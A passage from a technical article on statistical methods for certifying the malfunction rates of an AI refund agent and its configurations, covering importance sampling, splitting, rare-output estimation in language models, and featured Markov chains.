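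The reliability of the guarantee depends on the prior. Suppose a supplier offers the shop 100 configurations, of which 90 have a malfunction probability of 1.1% and 10 have one of 0.01%. The shop runs each configuration 299 times and accepts those that never malfunction. On average, about 3.3 of the bad configurations and 9.7 of the good ones pass. About a quarter of the accepted configurations therefore exceed the limit, even though each bad configuration has less than a 5% chance of passing. A Bayesian analysis that used the supplier's actual mix as its prior would report this risk correctly, but one that used a uniform prior would put it at about 5%.

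Meggendorfer and colleagues do not recommend credible intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for Markov systems in general, though they accept these intervals where a prior is known. The gambler in a confidence sequence also starts from something like a prior, but a poor choice only widens the intervals, and their coverage stays at 95% or more.

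## Estimating rare malfunctions

The shop can check its 1% target by plain simulation. When a malfunction is much rarer, nearly every run ends without one and the cost climbs steeply. The useful measure of precision is then the *relative error*, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true probability p. The fraction of malfunctions in n independent runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), so

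relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

Estimating a malfunction probability p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 malfunctions, however rare they are, and therefore about 100/p runs. That is about 10,000 runs if p is 1%, and 10⁸ runs if p is 10⁻⁶, which would take 190 years of computing at a minute per run. For p = 10⁻⁹, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about 10¹¹. Better stopping rules can't remove the need for so many runs. *Improvements in Statistical Model Checking* (Parmentier, 2025) proves a limit on the efficiency of a large class of algorithms that decide during sampling when to stop.

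Such small probabilities matter for systems with many users. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would happen about 2,500 times a day.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* simulates an altered system in which malfunctions are common, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the shop improves its agent, and the four-state chain now has the true probabilities below. The last column gives the altered probabilities that an engineer uses for the simulation.

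| From | To | True | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | working | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| working | degraded | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| working | success | 0.199 | 0.10 |
| degraded | working | 0.699 | 0.20 |
| degraded | degraded | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| degraded | malfunction | 0.001 | 0.50 |

With a horizon of three steps, only three paths lead from the working state to a malfunction. Each path has a *weight*, which is its true probability divided by its altered probability.

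| Path | True | Altered | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| working, degraded, malfunction | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| working, working, degraded, malfunction | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.10 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| working, degraded, degraded, malfunction | 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.075 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The true malfunction probability is the sum of the second column, 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. In the altered chain, 42.5% of runs malfunction. Each run that malfunctions counts as its weight instead of 1, and every other run counts as 0. If 243, 108 and 71 of 1,000 runs take the three malfunctioning paths, their weights add up to 2,120 × 10⁻⁶, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of 2.12 × 10⁻⁶.

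The proof that the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, takes one line. Write P(π) for the true probability of a path π, Q(π) for its altered probability, and F(π) for 1 if the path malfunctions and 0 if not. The average score of a run in the altered chain is

Σ Q(π) · [P(π)/Q(π)] · F(π) = Σ P(π) · F(π) = p

The Q's cancel, but only where Q(π) is above zero, so every malfunctioning path that is possible in the true chain must remain possible in the altered one. If the engineer had set the probability of staying in the working state to zero, the second path would never appear, and the estimate would settle at 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ no matter how many runs followed.

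In this example, 164 runs give a relative error of 10%, whereas plain simulation would need 48 million. The engineer can also compute a sound confidence interval, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to any score with a known maximum, and no run here scores more than 8 × 10⁻⁶. At 95% confidence, 2,677 runs give an interval that extends 0.21 × 10⁻⁶ on either side of the estimate. The counts of 164 and 2,677 runs overstate the method's usual efficiency, because the engineer knew the whole chain when choosing the altered probabilities.

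### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Suppose a less careful engineer makes malfunctions as frequent as possible. The working state now leads to the degraded state with probability 0.999, and the degraded state leads to malfunction with the same probability. In each state, the other two moves share the remaining 0.001 equally. All three malfunctioning paths are still possible, so the proof still holds.

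The shortest path now has an altered probability of 0.998 and a weight of 1.002 × 10⁻⁶. In 82% of batches of 100 runs, every run takes this path. All the scores are then identical, so the estimated variance is zero, and the estimate is 1.002 × 10⁻⁶, less than half the true value. The rest of the probability lies on two paths that each occur about once in 2,000 runs. One of them has a weight of 0.0016, and if it appears in a batch of 100, the estimate is about eight times the true value. These rare overestimates raise the average estimate to the true value. The true relative error of a batch is 182%.

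Yang and colleagues split the variance of such an estimate into two parts. One comes from the scarcity of malfunctions in the altered system, and the other from unequal weights among the runs that malfunction. For a single run, in units of p², the careful engineer's choice gives 1.35 for scarcity and 0.28 for unequal weights, while the careless choice gives 0.001 and about 331.

A common diagnostic, the *effective sample size*, divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. It would not detect the mistake, because 100 equal weights give an effective sample size of 100, the highest possible for 100 runs. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights cannot rule out the possibility that the runs missed some paths.

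By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that is never negative exceeds 20 times the true value p at most 5% of the time. So with 95% confidence, p is at least a twentieth of the estimate. Without a known maximum weight, there is no matching upper bound, which the shop needs to release a configuration.

### Importance splitting

*Importance splitting* keeps the chain's transition probabilities unchanged and starts more runs from states closer to a malfunction. The engineer defines a series of levels leading to the malfunction, saves the state of every run that reaches the first level, starts new runs from the saved states, and repeats this at each further level. The estimated probability of a malfunction is the product of the fractions of runs that reach each level from the previous one.

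In the improved chain, the probability of a malfunction within 40 steps is 7.18 × 10⁻⁶. The only useful intermediate level is the degraded state. Of 10,000 runs that start in the working state, about 50 reach it. The engineer saves the state of each of those 50 runs, with the number of steps left, and starts 200 new runs from each. About 14 of these 10,000 new runs malfunction. The estimate is 50/10,000 × 14/10,000 = 7 × 10⁻⁶, with a relative error of about 30%. Plain simulation with 20,000 runs would most likely produce no malfunctions.

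More levels help when the system has them. If the runs at different levels are independent, the squared relative error is roughly the sum of (1 − pᵢ)/(N·pᵢ) over the levels, where pᵢ is the fraction of runs that pass level i and N is the number of runs per level. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ with six levels of 0.1 and 1,000 runs per level gives a relative error of 23%. Plain simulation would need over 18 million runs to match that. The real error is usually larger because runs restarted from the same saved state share its history, so one unusually dangerous conversation can lead to most of the malfunctions.

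Every run that ends in the malfunction must also pass through each level. For the refund agent, "has accepted a false claim" fails as a first level, because an agent that misreads the refund policy can pay a forbidden refund to an honest customer without accepting a false claim. The estimate would leave out these malfunctions, and the fractions would not show that they were missing.

### What a learned system allows

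To apply importance sampling to a language model, the engineer needs the probability of each token under both the original model and the altered one. The weight of a run is the product, over all its tokens, of the ratio of the original probability to the altered one. Small differences compound over a long run. If the ratio is 1.01 for each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is about 21,000.

The refund agent's runs also contain customers' messages and replies from tools. The shop doesn't need to know the probabilities of these messages and replies, as long as it alters only the model. Simulated customers and a dummy payment system that behave the same way in both versions contribute the same factors to P and Q, so those factors cancel in P/Q. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the formula for conversations with a simulated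 user, though they tested only single answers.

Splitting doesn't need token probabilities, but it does need states that the engineer can save and restart. For the refund agent, a state includes the conversation, the contents of the order and payment databases, and the simulated customer's memory. The shop can copy all of this in a sandbox, but it can't return a real customer to an earlier point in the conversation or erase a request from a courier's live booking service. With a model behind an outside provider's interface, the shop can usually resend a saved conversation, but if the provider keeps hidden reasoning or memory on its own servers, the restarted run may not begin from the same state.

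### Rare outputs of language models

Research on language models has mostly addressed simpler questions than the shop's. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a small model would rank a particular token first on randomly drawn inputs. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. Importance sampling had the lower average error, but the errors were measured after a calibration step that used the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that these probabilities are unknown in practice.

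For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no suitable input, so the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu instead applied splitting to the activations of models with one, two and four layers to estimate probabilities from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹. Their method samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, so it is unbiased only to the extent that the fit is accurate. It often beat the best older activation method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

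Other researchers fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's own randomness produces a bad answer. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. To estimate each probability more efficiently, the team made the model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its activations, then sampled answers from this altered model and weighted them to correct for the change. The estimates matched those from plain simulation but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

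That check gives little information about probabilities below 10⁻⁴, because the plain estimates used 10,000 samples and the comparison left out requests for which plain simulation found nothing. One of the importance-sampling estimates is 5 × 10⁻¹², for a request to the model Phi-4. It may be correct, but importance sampling also gives very low estimates when it misses the most likely ways for an event to happen. An innocent rewording of the same request raised the estimate to 1.5 × 10⁻³, so even a correct estimate for one wording would be weak evidence of how the model handles the request in general.

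Angell and colleagues also list the judge, a language model that labels answers as harmful, as a source of error. When harmful answers are rare, the judge's mistakes can account for most of the estimate. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a true rate of one in a million will look about a hundred times too high. The shop's payment-log script largely avoids this problem.

Yang and colleagues studied rarer events by choosing ones whose probabilities they could check. Most of their 319 events were a particular token appearing in a continuation of up to 50 tokens. They could calculate a reference value for these events without waiting for the token to appear, by adding up its probability at every position before its first appearance. Their method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often and penalizes it for departing too far from the original.

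For 60 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, 128 samples after training were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the reference, on average. For events between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, plain simulation took more than 800 times as much computation as the method, including training. For a more common three-word sequence, with probability 0.26%, training brought the method's computation to about 59 times that of plain simulation. When three words could appear in any order, plain simulation took at most 11 times as much computation as the method. An agent can usually reach a malfunction by many routes, so this result is probably the closest guide to what the shop could expect.

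*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that biases the sampling with a score and changes existing answers piece by piece. When Yang and colleagues ran this method on their own events, it found none with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

Liu and colleagues applied splitting to partly written answers. They keep a fixed number of unfinished answers, each with a share of the total probability. At checkpoints they group similar answers, copy those in thinly populated groups and drop some from crowded ones, then adjust the shares so that each group's total stays the same. They proved that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but a poor grouping can still make it useless. In a test with toxic stories from a small model, random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of attempts. Grouping by the model's internal activations at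 first, and by a toxicity score later, reduced this to 3%.

Even so, the best version only halved the number of samples that plain simulation needs, and a single attempt with 14,336 samples still had a relative error of about 160%. The reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ was itself uncertain, because it came from about a million plain samples, of which only about 13 were toxic stories. Its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.66 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the small differences in accuracy that the paper reports between the better methods on this prompt mean little.

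Splitting had a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changed after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and rescored the old samples. On one prompt, the estimates from two methods that sample from an altered distribution were about 60% off, while those from the best versions of splitting were within 2%. A shop that revises its refund policy would benefit similarly, because it could rescore its saved runs.

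Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, were the only ones in these studies to test leading commercial models. They applied splitting to prompts, which requires only sending prompts and reading the answers. The event was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. They generated 1,000 random prompts, kept the 100 with the longest answers, varied these to get 1,000 prompts whose answers were all above that length threshold, and repeated the selection. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 to 1,719 to 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last set of prompts produced answers of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴, from 3,700 prompts.

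This probability refers to an artificial distribution of prompts that a second, smaller model helps to generate. Replacing that smaller model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Although their method is precise, Eshra and colleagues have no operational profile of the kind discussed for the refund agent, and they say that the figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. They claim accuracy only in the range where they could compare their estimates with plain simulation.

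In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from test prompts instead. They estimated the probability of a bad output for each of many prompts, fitted a curve to the riskiest ones, and used it to forecast the highest probability among the far larger number of prompts that users would send. Estimating each probability by sampling would have taken too much computation, so they used substitutes such as the probability of one fixed harmful answer. The forecast depends on future prompts resembling the test prompts and on the curve holding beyond the data. The improvements they leave to future work include testing the fit and estimating uncertainty.

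None of these results on language models gives a sound upper bound on the probability of a rare failure. Angell and colleagues can guarantee a maximum weight by mixing the original model into the altered one at every token, but with equal shares and a 100-token answer, that maximum is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is far too large for Hoeffding's inequality to be useful. To certify a malfunction probability below 10⁻⁶, the shop would still need about three million runs without a malfunction. It can use the methods that need fewer runs to learn which failures to look for, and their results can give it good reason to reject a configuration.

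## Estimating a whole family of configurations

A bound on one configuration does not cover the other 23. Someone who asks whether "the refund agent" meets its target might want to know about each configuration, the worst one, the average over all requests, or the share of configurations above 1%. Suppose 23 configurations each malfunction with probability 0.2%, the last malfunctions with probability 12%, and all 24 handle the same number of requests. The last column below gives the number of runs that would certify a family against the 1% limit at 95% confidence if every run were clean.

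| Question | Answer in this example | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for each configuration | 0.2% for 23, 12% for one | 615 each, 14,760 in all |
| Probability for the worst | 12% | 299 each, 7,176 in all |
| Average over all requests | 0.69% | 299 in all |
| Share of configurations above 1% | 1 in 24 | the same 14,760 |

The average is useful for budgeting because it gives the expected number of forbidden refunds, about 692 per 100,000 requests. It is a poor basis for a release decision, because it meets the 1% target even though 500 of those 692 refunds come from a single configuration whose rate is 12 times the target. The average also depends on how requests are divided among the configurations. If the bad configuration became the default and handled half of all requests, the average would rise to 6.1% even if no configuration changed.

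A test of the average can miss a bad configuration. If the shop draws a configuration at random for each run, in proportion to use, every run malfunctions with the average probability, so 299 clean runs are enough to certify that the average is at most 1%. But each configuration gets only about 12 of those runs, and one that malfunctions 12% of the time has a 22% chance of completing all 12 without a malfunction.

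### Testing the configurations one by one

If a configuration must complete 299 runs without a malfunction to pass, one whose malfunction probability is just above the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If all 24 configurations were that bad, the chance that at least one passed would be about 70%.

The usual correction is the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The shop therefore divides its permitted 5% by 24 and requires

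N ≥ ln(0.05/24) / ln(0.99) = 614.3

If each configuration needs 615 clean runs to pass, the shop can be 95% confident that *none* of those that pass has a malfunction probability above 1%. This holds even if the tests of different configurations depend on each other, so the shop can send the same simulated customers to all 24. If the tests were independent, an exact calculation would lower the required number of runs per configuration only to 612.

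A shop that will release either the whole family or nothing needs no correction, because it makes a mistake only if every configuration passes, including the worst one. If the worst one is above the limit, it gets through 299 runs without a malfunction at most 5% of the time. The correction is necessary when the shop intends to keep whichever configurations pass and drop the others, because then any one of the 24 could be wrongly kept.

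Clean-run plans, which allow no malfunctions, reject good configurations even more often here than in a single test. A configuration with a malfunction probability of 0.1% has only a 54% chance of completing 615 runs without a malfunction. If the shop instead runs each configuration 1,208 times and allows each up to three malfunctions, the joint guarantee is the same and such a configuration passes 97% of the time, but the total rises to 28,992 runs.

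The number of runs per configuration grows only with the logarithm of the family's size, but the total grows much faster because each additional on/off feature doubles the number of configurations. Ten such features give 1,024 configurations, which need 988 clean runs each, or just over a million in all. For a family that large, the shop might settle for a bound on the share of configurations that exceed the 1% limit. If it draws 62 configurations at random and each completes 299 clean runs, it can be 95% confident that this share is at most 5%. This takes 18,538 runs however large the family is, but it doesn't identify which configurations exceed the limit.

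### What the runs cost

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, measured how much longer statistical model checking takes when the simulation includes a language model. They used a standard model of residential segregation, in which simulated residents on a grid move house if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. In one version, a small language model decided which neighbours were similar for a single resident, and in the other, a fixed rule decided this for every resident. Both versions needed 20 runs of 60 steps to reach the chosen precision, and their results did not differ significantly. The fixed-rule version took about 2 seconds, while the language-model version took 8,917 seconds, at about 7.3 seconds per call to the model.

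At that speed, with one call per step, 14,760 runs of the refund agent would take 50 days if every run lasted all 40 steps. At the four-state chain's average of 6.8 steps per run, they would take 8.5 days. The shop can run many simulations in parallel, but it still pays for every call, including those needed to simulate customers. In their experiment, Blando and colleagues also accepted intervals up to 0.1 wide, or ten percentage points for a probability, which is far too wide to check a 1% limit.

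### Reporting the best configuration

Suppose the shop runs each configuration 1,000 times and advertises the estimate for the one with the fewest malfunctions. If all 24 have a true malfunction probability of 1%, each should malfunction about 10 times, but the lowest of the 24 counts averages 4.4. The advertised figure would therefore be about 0.44%, less than half the true value. This is called *selection bias*. Each configuration's estimate is right on average, but choosing the lowest count favors configurations that happened to malfunction less often than expected.

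The ordinary confidence bound does not protect against this. A count of 4 in 1,000 gives a one-sided bound of 0.91%, and in half of such tests at least one configuration has a count that low. If the allowed error probability is divided by 24, a configuration is certified only if it malfunctions at most once in 1,000 runs, and the chance that any of the 24 does so by luck is about 1%.

Testing the chosen configuration on fresh runs usually takes fewer runs than applying the correction. The shop could run each configuration 100 times, choose one for any reason, and then test only that one with 299 new runs. Because the earlier results have no influence on the new ones, the shop can certify its choice at the full 95% if all 299 runs are clean. The total is 2,699 runs instead of 14,760. The shop must leave the winner's first 100 runs out of the second test, since it chose the winner based on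 them. If the winner fails and the shop moves on to the runner-up, it is again testing several configurations and needs the correction.

### One chain for the whole family

The plans above treat the 24 configurations as unrelated systems, but configurations often have much in common, and a model that represents the common part once can save work. In *Verification for Reliable Product Lines*, Cordy, Heymans and colleagues (2013) defined such a model, the *featured discrete-time Markov chain*. It has one set of states for the whole family. Each transition has a *probability profile*, a function that gives the transition's probability in each configuration. A profile can assign any values, provided that the probabilities of all transitions from each state add up to 1 in every valid configuration. Using the values for a single configuration gives an ordinary Markov chain, which Cordy and colleagues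 call a projection.

For example, the shop might add an optional guard to its agent, a separate check on each payment before it goes out. Let g be 1 if the guard is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose the guard stops half of the forbidden refunds in the four-state chain and sends those requests back to the working state. Only one row of the chain changes:

| From | to working | to degraded | to success | to malfunction |
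|---|---|---|---|---|
| degraded | 0.60 + 0.05g | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 − 0.05g |

With no limit on the number of steps, the equations for the malfunction probabilities from working (w) and from degraded (d) become

w = 0.80w + 0.05d

d = (0.60 + 0.05g)w + 0.30d + 0.10 − 0.05g

The first gives w = d/4 as before, and substituting this into the second gives

w = (2 − g) / (44 − g)

The probability of a malfunction is 2/44 = 1/22, or 4.55%, without the guard and 1/43, or 2.33%, with it. The guard halves the chance of a malfunction at each step from the degraded state, but it doesn't quite halve the total, because a request that returns to the working state can go wrong again. Even with the guard, this chain misses the 1% target.

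The *parametric* method solves the equations once with g left in, then substitutes 0 or 1. Cordy and colleagues compared it with checking every configuration separately and with a search that follows all configurations together up to a bounded depth. Checking separately was the least efficient of the three, especially as the number of configurations grew. A weakness of the parametric method is that the formula becomes more complicated with every transition that depends on a feature.

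### Sampling all configurations at once

When the chain is too large to solve, the tester can sample paths from it. *Verification of Variability-Intensive Stochastic Systems with Statistical Model Checking* (Lazreg, Cordy and Legay, 2022) presents a method in which each sampled path contributes to the estimate for every configuration. The algorithm produces one path as follows.

1. Start in an initial state.
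2. List the next states that at least one configuration can reach, and pick one of them with equal probability, ignoring the real transition probabilities.
3. Multiply the path's profile by the profile of the chosen transition. This keeps track of how likely the path is in each configuration.
4. Multiply the path's sampling probability by 1 divided by the number of states on the list.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the path reaches a malfunction or the horizon.

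This is importance sampling with a uniform random walk as the altered system, and a separate weight for each configuration. With Q and F as before, and P_v(π) for the probability of path π in configuration v, the estimate for v from n walks is

(1/n) · Σ F(πᵢ) · P_v(πᵢ) / Q(πᵢ)

The earlier proof that importance sampling is unbiased applies to each configuration separately, because the walk can follow every path that any configuration can take.

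In the refund chain, both working and degraded lead to three possible next states, so the walk picks each with probability 1/3. With a horizon of three steps, the weights are:

| Path | Probability in the walk | Weight, no guard | Weight, guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| working, degraded, malfunction | 1/9 | 0.045 | 0.0225 |
| working, working, degraded, malfunction | 1/27 | 0.108 | 0.054 |
| working, degraded, degraded, malfunction | 1/27 | 0.0405 | 0.02025 |

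Suppose 30 of 270 walks take the first path and 10 take each of the others. Without the guard, the weights add up to 2.835, and dividing by 270 gives 1.05%, the correct three-step probability. The same walks give 0.525% with the guard.

Lazreg and colleagues store each profile as an *algebraic decision diagram*, because a table of weights would be impractical for a family with thousands of configurations. The diagram branches on one feature at a time and has a number at the end of each branch. Configurations with the same number can share a branch. For the guard, the diagram has one fork and two ends, no matter how many other features the family has. The program can multiply and add whole diagrams, and the diagrams can exclude invalid combinations of features.

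The uniform walk is efficient on short runs. Without the guard, estimating the three-step probability to a relative error of 10% takes about 550 walks, compared with 9,400 ordinary simulations. Over 40 steps, a 10% relative error would take over a trillion walks, compared with about 2,100 ordinary simulations. The refund chain tends to stay in working for long stretches, while the walk leaves quickly, so the few walks that stay have very large weights. A path that remains in working for 38 steps and then goes through degraded to malfunction has a weight of about 10¹³.

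### Dividing by the right number

The formula above divides by n, the number of all walks. Lazreg and colleagues instead divide the total for configuration v by the number of sampled paths that v can execute. They state that this does not affect the proof they adapt, which comes from a method for chains with numerical parameters. *Parametric Statistical model checking of UAV flight plan* (Bao, Attiogbé and Delahaye, 2019), which applies that method to drones flying above crowds, states the condition that the chain must keep the same structure for every choice of parameters. Under that condition, all configurations can execute the same paths and the two ways of dividing agree, but they may differ when features are optional.

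A one-step example shows the difference. Configuration A pays a forbidden refund with probability 0.10 and otherwise finishes correctly. Configuration B pays a forbidden refund with probability 0.12, finishes correctly with probability 0.48 and hands the request to a human with probability 0.40. The walk takes each of these three outcomes with probability 1/3.

| | Configuration A | Configuration B |
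|---|---|---|
| True malfunction probability | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Weight of a malfunctioning walk | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Total from 300 walks, 100 of each outcome | 30 | 36 |
| Divided by all 300 walks | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Paths the configuration can execute | 200 | 300 |
| Divided by executable paths | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Dividing by the number of executable paths overestimates A's malfunction probability by 50% and ranks the two configurations in the wrong order. Running more walks doesn't correct this. In general, if a walk has probability q of producing a path that v can execute, this estimate is on average 1/q times the true value. Paths that A cannot execute have to count as zeros, but dividing by only the executable paths leaves them out of the average.

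### What the experiments measured

Lazreg and colleagues tested their method on two models. One is a network of medical sensors worn on the body, with 10 configurations and a horizon of 30 steps. The other is the controller of a pump that drains a mine, with 448 configurations and a horizon of 50 steps. Family methods are meant for systems like the pump controller, whose shared model has 250,561 states, whereas separate models of all 448 configurations have 889,124 in total.

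The reference values came from a million simulations per configuration. For each method, the team calculated two correlations between its estimates and the reference values. Pearson's correlation is 1 if the estimates lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the reference values. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of configurations that the method puts in the right order, minus the share it puts in the wrong order. With 10 configurations there are 45 pairs, so a method that orders 40 correctly and 5 incorrectly scores 0.778.

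The table shows Pearson's correlation first and Kendall's second. "Uniform" means a uniform walk on each configuration separately, and "ordinary" means simulation with the configuration's real probabilities. The methane property concerns whether gas keeps appearing and clearing, and the water property concerns whether the pump can stay off permanently while the water is high.

| Model | Budget | Whole family | One by one, uniform | One by one, ordinary |
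|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body sensors | 100 | 0.939 / 0.778 | 0.968 / 0.809 | 0.967 / 0.733 |
| Body sensors | 100,000 | 0.966 / 0.956 | 1.000 / 0.956 | 0.999 / 0.822 |
| Pump, methane | 250 | 0.959 / 0.778 | 0.976 / 0.641 | 0.828 / 0.756 |
| Pump, methane | 2,000 | 0.960 / 0.777 | 0.995 / 0.715 | 0.829 / 0.761 |
| Pump, water | 250 | 0.903 / 0.858 | 0.959 / 0.786 | 0.780 / 0.750 |
| Pump, water | 2,000 | 0.904 / 0.877 | 0.983 / 0.837 | 0.786 / 0.832 |

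The family method ranked the pump configurations better than separate uniform walks did, most clearly with small budgets. Lazreg and colleagues explain that many of these configurations have nearly equal probabilities, so the ranking changes when separate walks give each one its own random error. Shared walks give them all a similar error. On the sensor network, where every random transition depends on the features, separate uniform walks ranked the configurations at least as well as the family method. Separate uniform walks also had the higher Pearson correlation in every comparison on both models.

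The family method's Pearson correlations hardly change on the pump, even when the budget grows eightfold. Lazreg and colleagues take this as a sign that a small budget is enough. But an estimate that is right on average should keep getting closer to the truth with a larger budget, as the separate uniform walks did. A bias that differs between configurations, such as the one from dividing by executable paths, would produce such a plateau. It may not be the only cause, because ordinary simulation also stays near 0.83 on the methane property when it should approach 1. There may be some other mismatch between the programs and the reference values.

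The pump was also a favourable test for uniform walks. The original model had no probabilities, and the team added them by making alternative transitions equally likely, which is close to what the walk does. The size of the saving is hard to judge. According to the paper, the separate tests shared their budget equally among the configurations, but 250 walks cannot be shared equally among 448 configurations, so the figure for the pump presumably means something else. The team noticed no difference in computing performance between the methods.

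A high correlation does not put a confidence bound on any configuration's malfunction probability. If three configurations have true malfunction probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3%, estimates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% score a perfect 1 on both correlation measures, and the shop would release all three. Lazreg and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations are suited to comparing configurations and do not show the size of the errors. Bao and colleagues provide a confidence interval for every choice of parameters, but it relies on the normal approximation, so it has the same coverage problem as the Wald interval. The shop could use a family method to pick a promising configuration, then certify it with fresh runs.

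### Exact analysis of a family

If the whole model is available and not too large, the shop can avoid sampling error. *ProFeat* (Chrszon, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that adds features to PRISM's modelling language. The program can translate a family into one large PRISM model with a start state for each configuration, or into a separate model for each. Both translations give the same answers, but the time they take can differ greatly.

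| Family | Configurations | Size of joint model | Total size of separate models | Joint, seconds | Separate, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body sensors | 298 | 5,651 | 111,507 | 1 | 129 |
| Elevator, 4 floors | 64 | 420,448 | 13,519,274 | 15 | 910 |
| Locking protocol, 1 to 9 writers | 9 | 134,236 | 134,190 | 49 | 26 |

The sizes are the numbers of nodes in the decision diagrams that store the models. Sensor networks with different sensors share most of their behaviour, and their joint diagram is about a twentieth of the total size of the separate ones. Versions of the locking protocol with different numbers of writers share almost nothing, so their joint diagram is as large as the separate ones combined, and the joint analysis takes longer. Separate analyses can also run in parallel. Running 32 at a time took 25 seconds for the sensor network, which reduces the joint model's speed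 advantage from over 100-fold to 25-fold. Chrszon and colleagues found neither approach clearly better overall, though the joint analysis did well on typical product lines, where a common base contains most of the behaviour and each feature adds a little.

ProFeat also simplifies the results. For the sensor network, it condensed 298 probabilities between 94.5% and 97.9% into a small diagram. The user needs to choose only 5 of the 16 features to know the reliability to two decimal places, and each additional type of measurement lowers it. A similar diagram for the refund agent might show that retrieval makes no difference and that wide permissions matter only with one base model.

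A configuration can change during a run, for example when an agent loads a new tool halfway through a request. *Statistical Model Checking for Product Lines* presents QFLan, a language for modelling systems that can install and remove features while they run. A tester can simulate such a model to estimate how likely some behaviour is, what a product costs on average, and how likely a given feature is to be installed or removed. Lazreg and colleagues instead assume that features stay fixed throughout a run, as the shop does with its 24 configurations.

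### When AI configurations share enough behaviour

All these family methods start from a chain whose probabilities are already known for every configuration. Simulating such a chain takes little computation, as with the two-second version of the segregation model. For an AI agent, the expensive part is running the agent to find the probabilities (the subject of the next section), so the shop saves money only if a run of one configuration also provides information about another.

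Reweighting works well for the guard. Suppose the shop runs the agent without the guard and reweights the runs to estimate the probability of malfunction with it. A run's weight is multiplied by 0.65/0.60 each time the agent returns from degraded to working, and by 0.05/0.10 if it malfunctions. These factors are close enough to 1 that the shop can estimate the probabilities with and without the guard from the same 2,100 or so runs, each to a relative error of 10%. Separate tests would take about 2,100 runs without the guard and 4,200 with it.

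With the real agent, the shop doesn't know these factors, but it can apply the guard to recorded payments. A run is the same with and without the guard until the first payment that the guard blocks. From that point the shop has to generate new steps, because the agent will react to the refusal. If the shop saved the state, it can restart the run from there, as in importance splitting.

The shop's other features share less, and how much depends on how the engineers build them.

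- *Memory* changes nothing for a first-time customer if an empty memory leaves no trace in the prompt. Runs with new customers can then count for both settings, and only returning customers need separate runs.
- *Wide tool permissions* may have no effect until the agent tries to use one of the extra functions, provided the payment system enforces the limit and the prompt is the same. If the prompt lists the available functions, the two versions can differ from the first word.
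- *Retrieval* puts different text into the prompt. Once the first passage appears, the probability of every later token can change.
- *The base model* changes the probabilities of everything the agent writes, so the weights needed to reuse one model's runs for another would usually be too extreme.

A featured chain can represent the choice of base model, since a profile can contain any numbers. But if the three models behave differently in every state, the featured chain amounts to three separate chains, and runs of one model don't help estimate the others. At best, the shop can expect to pool runs within each base model, across its eight combinations of memory, retrieval and permissions.

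Testing the three features one at a time and adding up their effects would save more runs, but it fails when features interact, and Chrszon and colleagues point out that developers find interactions hard to predict. For example, a fraudster's false claim in the agent's memory might be harmless while the agent can only issue routine refunds, and wide permissions might be harmless while every conversation starts afresh. If only the combination is dangerous, testing one feature at a time will miss the problem, although 6 of the 24 configurations contain it.

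## Obtaining a chain from a learned system

Family methods need a chain's transition probabilities, but nobody can read these directly from a refund agent, because they depend on billions of network weights and on what customers write. The shop has three options. It can run the agent and count malfunctions, which requires no chain. It can combine the agent's learned decision rule with a mathematical model of the environment to produce a chain. Or it can fit a chain to recorded runs and analyse that chain instead of the agent.

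| Route | Main assumption | What a confidence bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent and count | Test conditions resemble real use | The agent under those conditions |
| Put the learned policy into an environment model | The model's probabilities are right | The policy in that model |
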